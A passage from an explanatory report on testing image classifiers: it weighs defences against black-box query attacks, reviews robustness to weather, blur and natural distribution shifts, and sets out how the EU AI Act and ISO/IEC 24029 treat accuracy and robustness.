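| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

The defence stops the standard attack on most images. Its worst result, 60.9% accuracy on WideResNet-50, offers limited reassurance because the annealing attack was weak even without a defence. The defence raised accuracy under that attack by only three to five percentage points. Fu and colleagues describe the worst result as the outcome when both sides play their best strategies, but it is only the worst result among the four versions they tried.

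Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the network's own gradients to choose the misleading scores. For each query, their defence works out which direction would reduce the margin, then looks for confidence scores that would point an attacker elsewhere while keeping the same class on top. This adds about 15% to the network's response time.

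With a limit of 1,000 queries and an L∞ distance of 0.05, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR10 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16. The successful attacks on the defended CIFAR10 network took 11 queries on average, so many of these images must have been misclassified after the first stripes and squares, before the scores could do much to guide or mislead the search.

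Javeri and colleagues also tested two adapted versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of images, less often than the ordinary attack, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-adapted attack could do. Their explanation for the defence's effect is incomplete. On CIFAR10, the false direction differed from the true one by only 25 to 28 degrees on average. A step 28 degrees off course still makes 88% of the intended progress, and attacks such as NES succeed with far worse estimates. Other effects, such as sudden jumps in the scores, probably matter too.

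Both defences make score-based testing harder without making the classifier's decisions more robust. The network gives every picture the same class as before, so every adversarial example still exists at the same distance. Gradient masking similarly hinders the search without removing the failures. Fu and colleagues state that their defence neither helps nor hinders label-only attacks, so a tester could switch to one such as RayS. An owner should therefore test the classifier without the defence and treat any added difficulty for attackers as a separate benefit.

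The false scores also affect honest users. In the example above, the true margin of 5.0 would give the top class 99.3% confidence if there were only two classes, but the reported margin of 0.30 gives 57%. A hospital or factory that sends doubtful pictures to a person would send this one unnecessarily. The gradient-confusion defence changed the scores of an ImageNet picture by an average L1 distance of 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence between classes. The maximum was 1.25, although Javeri and colleagues had set a limit of 0.5. They apply that limit before the final adjustments to the scores, which may explain the excess.

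### Weather, blur and new viewpoints

Bad weather affects most classifiers more often than attackers do. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the original photographs correctly but only about 39% of the damaged ones.

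A classifier that is robust to small changes handles some of this damage better and some of it worse. Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues found in 2019 that training on adversarial examples improved accuracy on noisy and blurred CIFAR10 images but reduced it under fog and low contrast. In one severe case, an ordinary network was 85% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55%. Fog and low contrast change the picture in broad, smooth patterns, and adversarially trained networks seem to depend more on such patterns because small changes can't easily disturb them.

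Results on new photographs give even less reason to expect a link. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published the same year, shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy on it was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts like these. Training on larger and more varied data helped more than most methods designed for robustness.

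Results from more recent networks support that last finding. Hendrycks and Dietterich's overall error score for damaged pictures is scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. A ResNet-50 scores about 77. The largest version of DINOv2, which Maxime Oquab and colleagues trained in 2023 on 142 million images without adversarial training, scores 28.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *OODRobustBench*, a 2024 study by Lin Li and colleagues of 706 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Networks with higher robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on familiar images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted ones, and the correlation was strong enough to predict one from the other. Robust accuracy still fell sharply after the shift. This result helps a tester choose between such networks when they will face attacks in new conditions, but it doesn't predict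 how accurately an ordinary network will classify images in fog.

A tester therefore has to measure performance under natural changes directly, which requires only pictures, labels and queries. Testing a classifier on 1,000 photographs under all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C takes 75,000 queries, or about $113 at Google's 2020 price.

### What the law and standards require

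Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its surroundings. Under the Article, backup systems are one way to achieve this.

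Adversarial examples fall under the cybersecurity requirement, and providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A service that detects suspicious queries could therefore count as such a measure, even though it leaves the classifier unchanged. The resilience requirement is separate, so a provider can't rely on detection alone to deal with fog or blur.

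The Article does not prescribe a black-box test or a pass mark. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, which the provider chooses to suit the system's purpose. An outside body assessing a system under Annex VII can request access to the trained model and its parameters if other reasonable means have proved insufficient, so white-box testing is also possible.

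These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" reports that an amending law moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15's requirements apply to them only if the Commission adds those requirements to the vehicle-approval rules.

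The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical methods, which measure performance on test data; formal methods, which try to prove properties of the network; and empirical methods, which include field trials. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods.

A black-box attack could contribute to the assessments described in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, while the proofs in Part 2 usually require the network's weights. Neither part requires a black-box test or sets a minimum robust accuracy. A company that says it follows the standard has therefore told a buyer which kinds of method it used, but the buyer still has to ask which changes the company tested, how large they were and how often the network failed.
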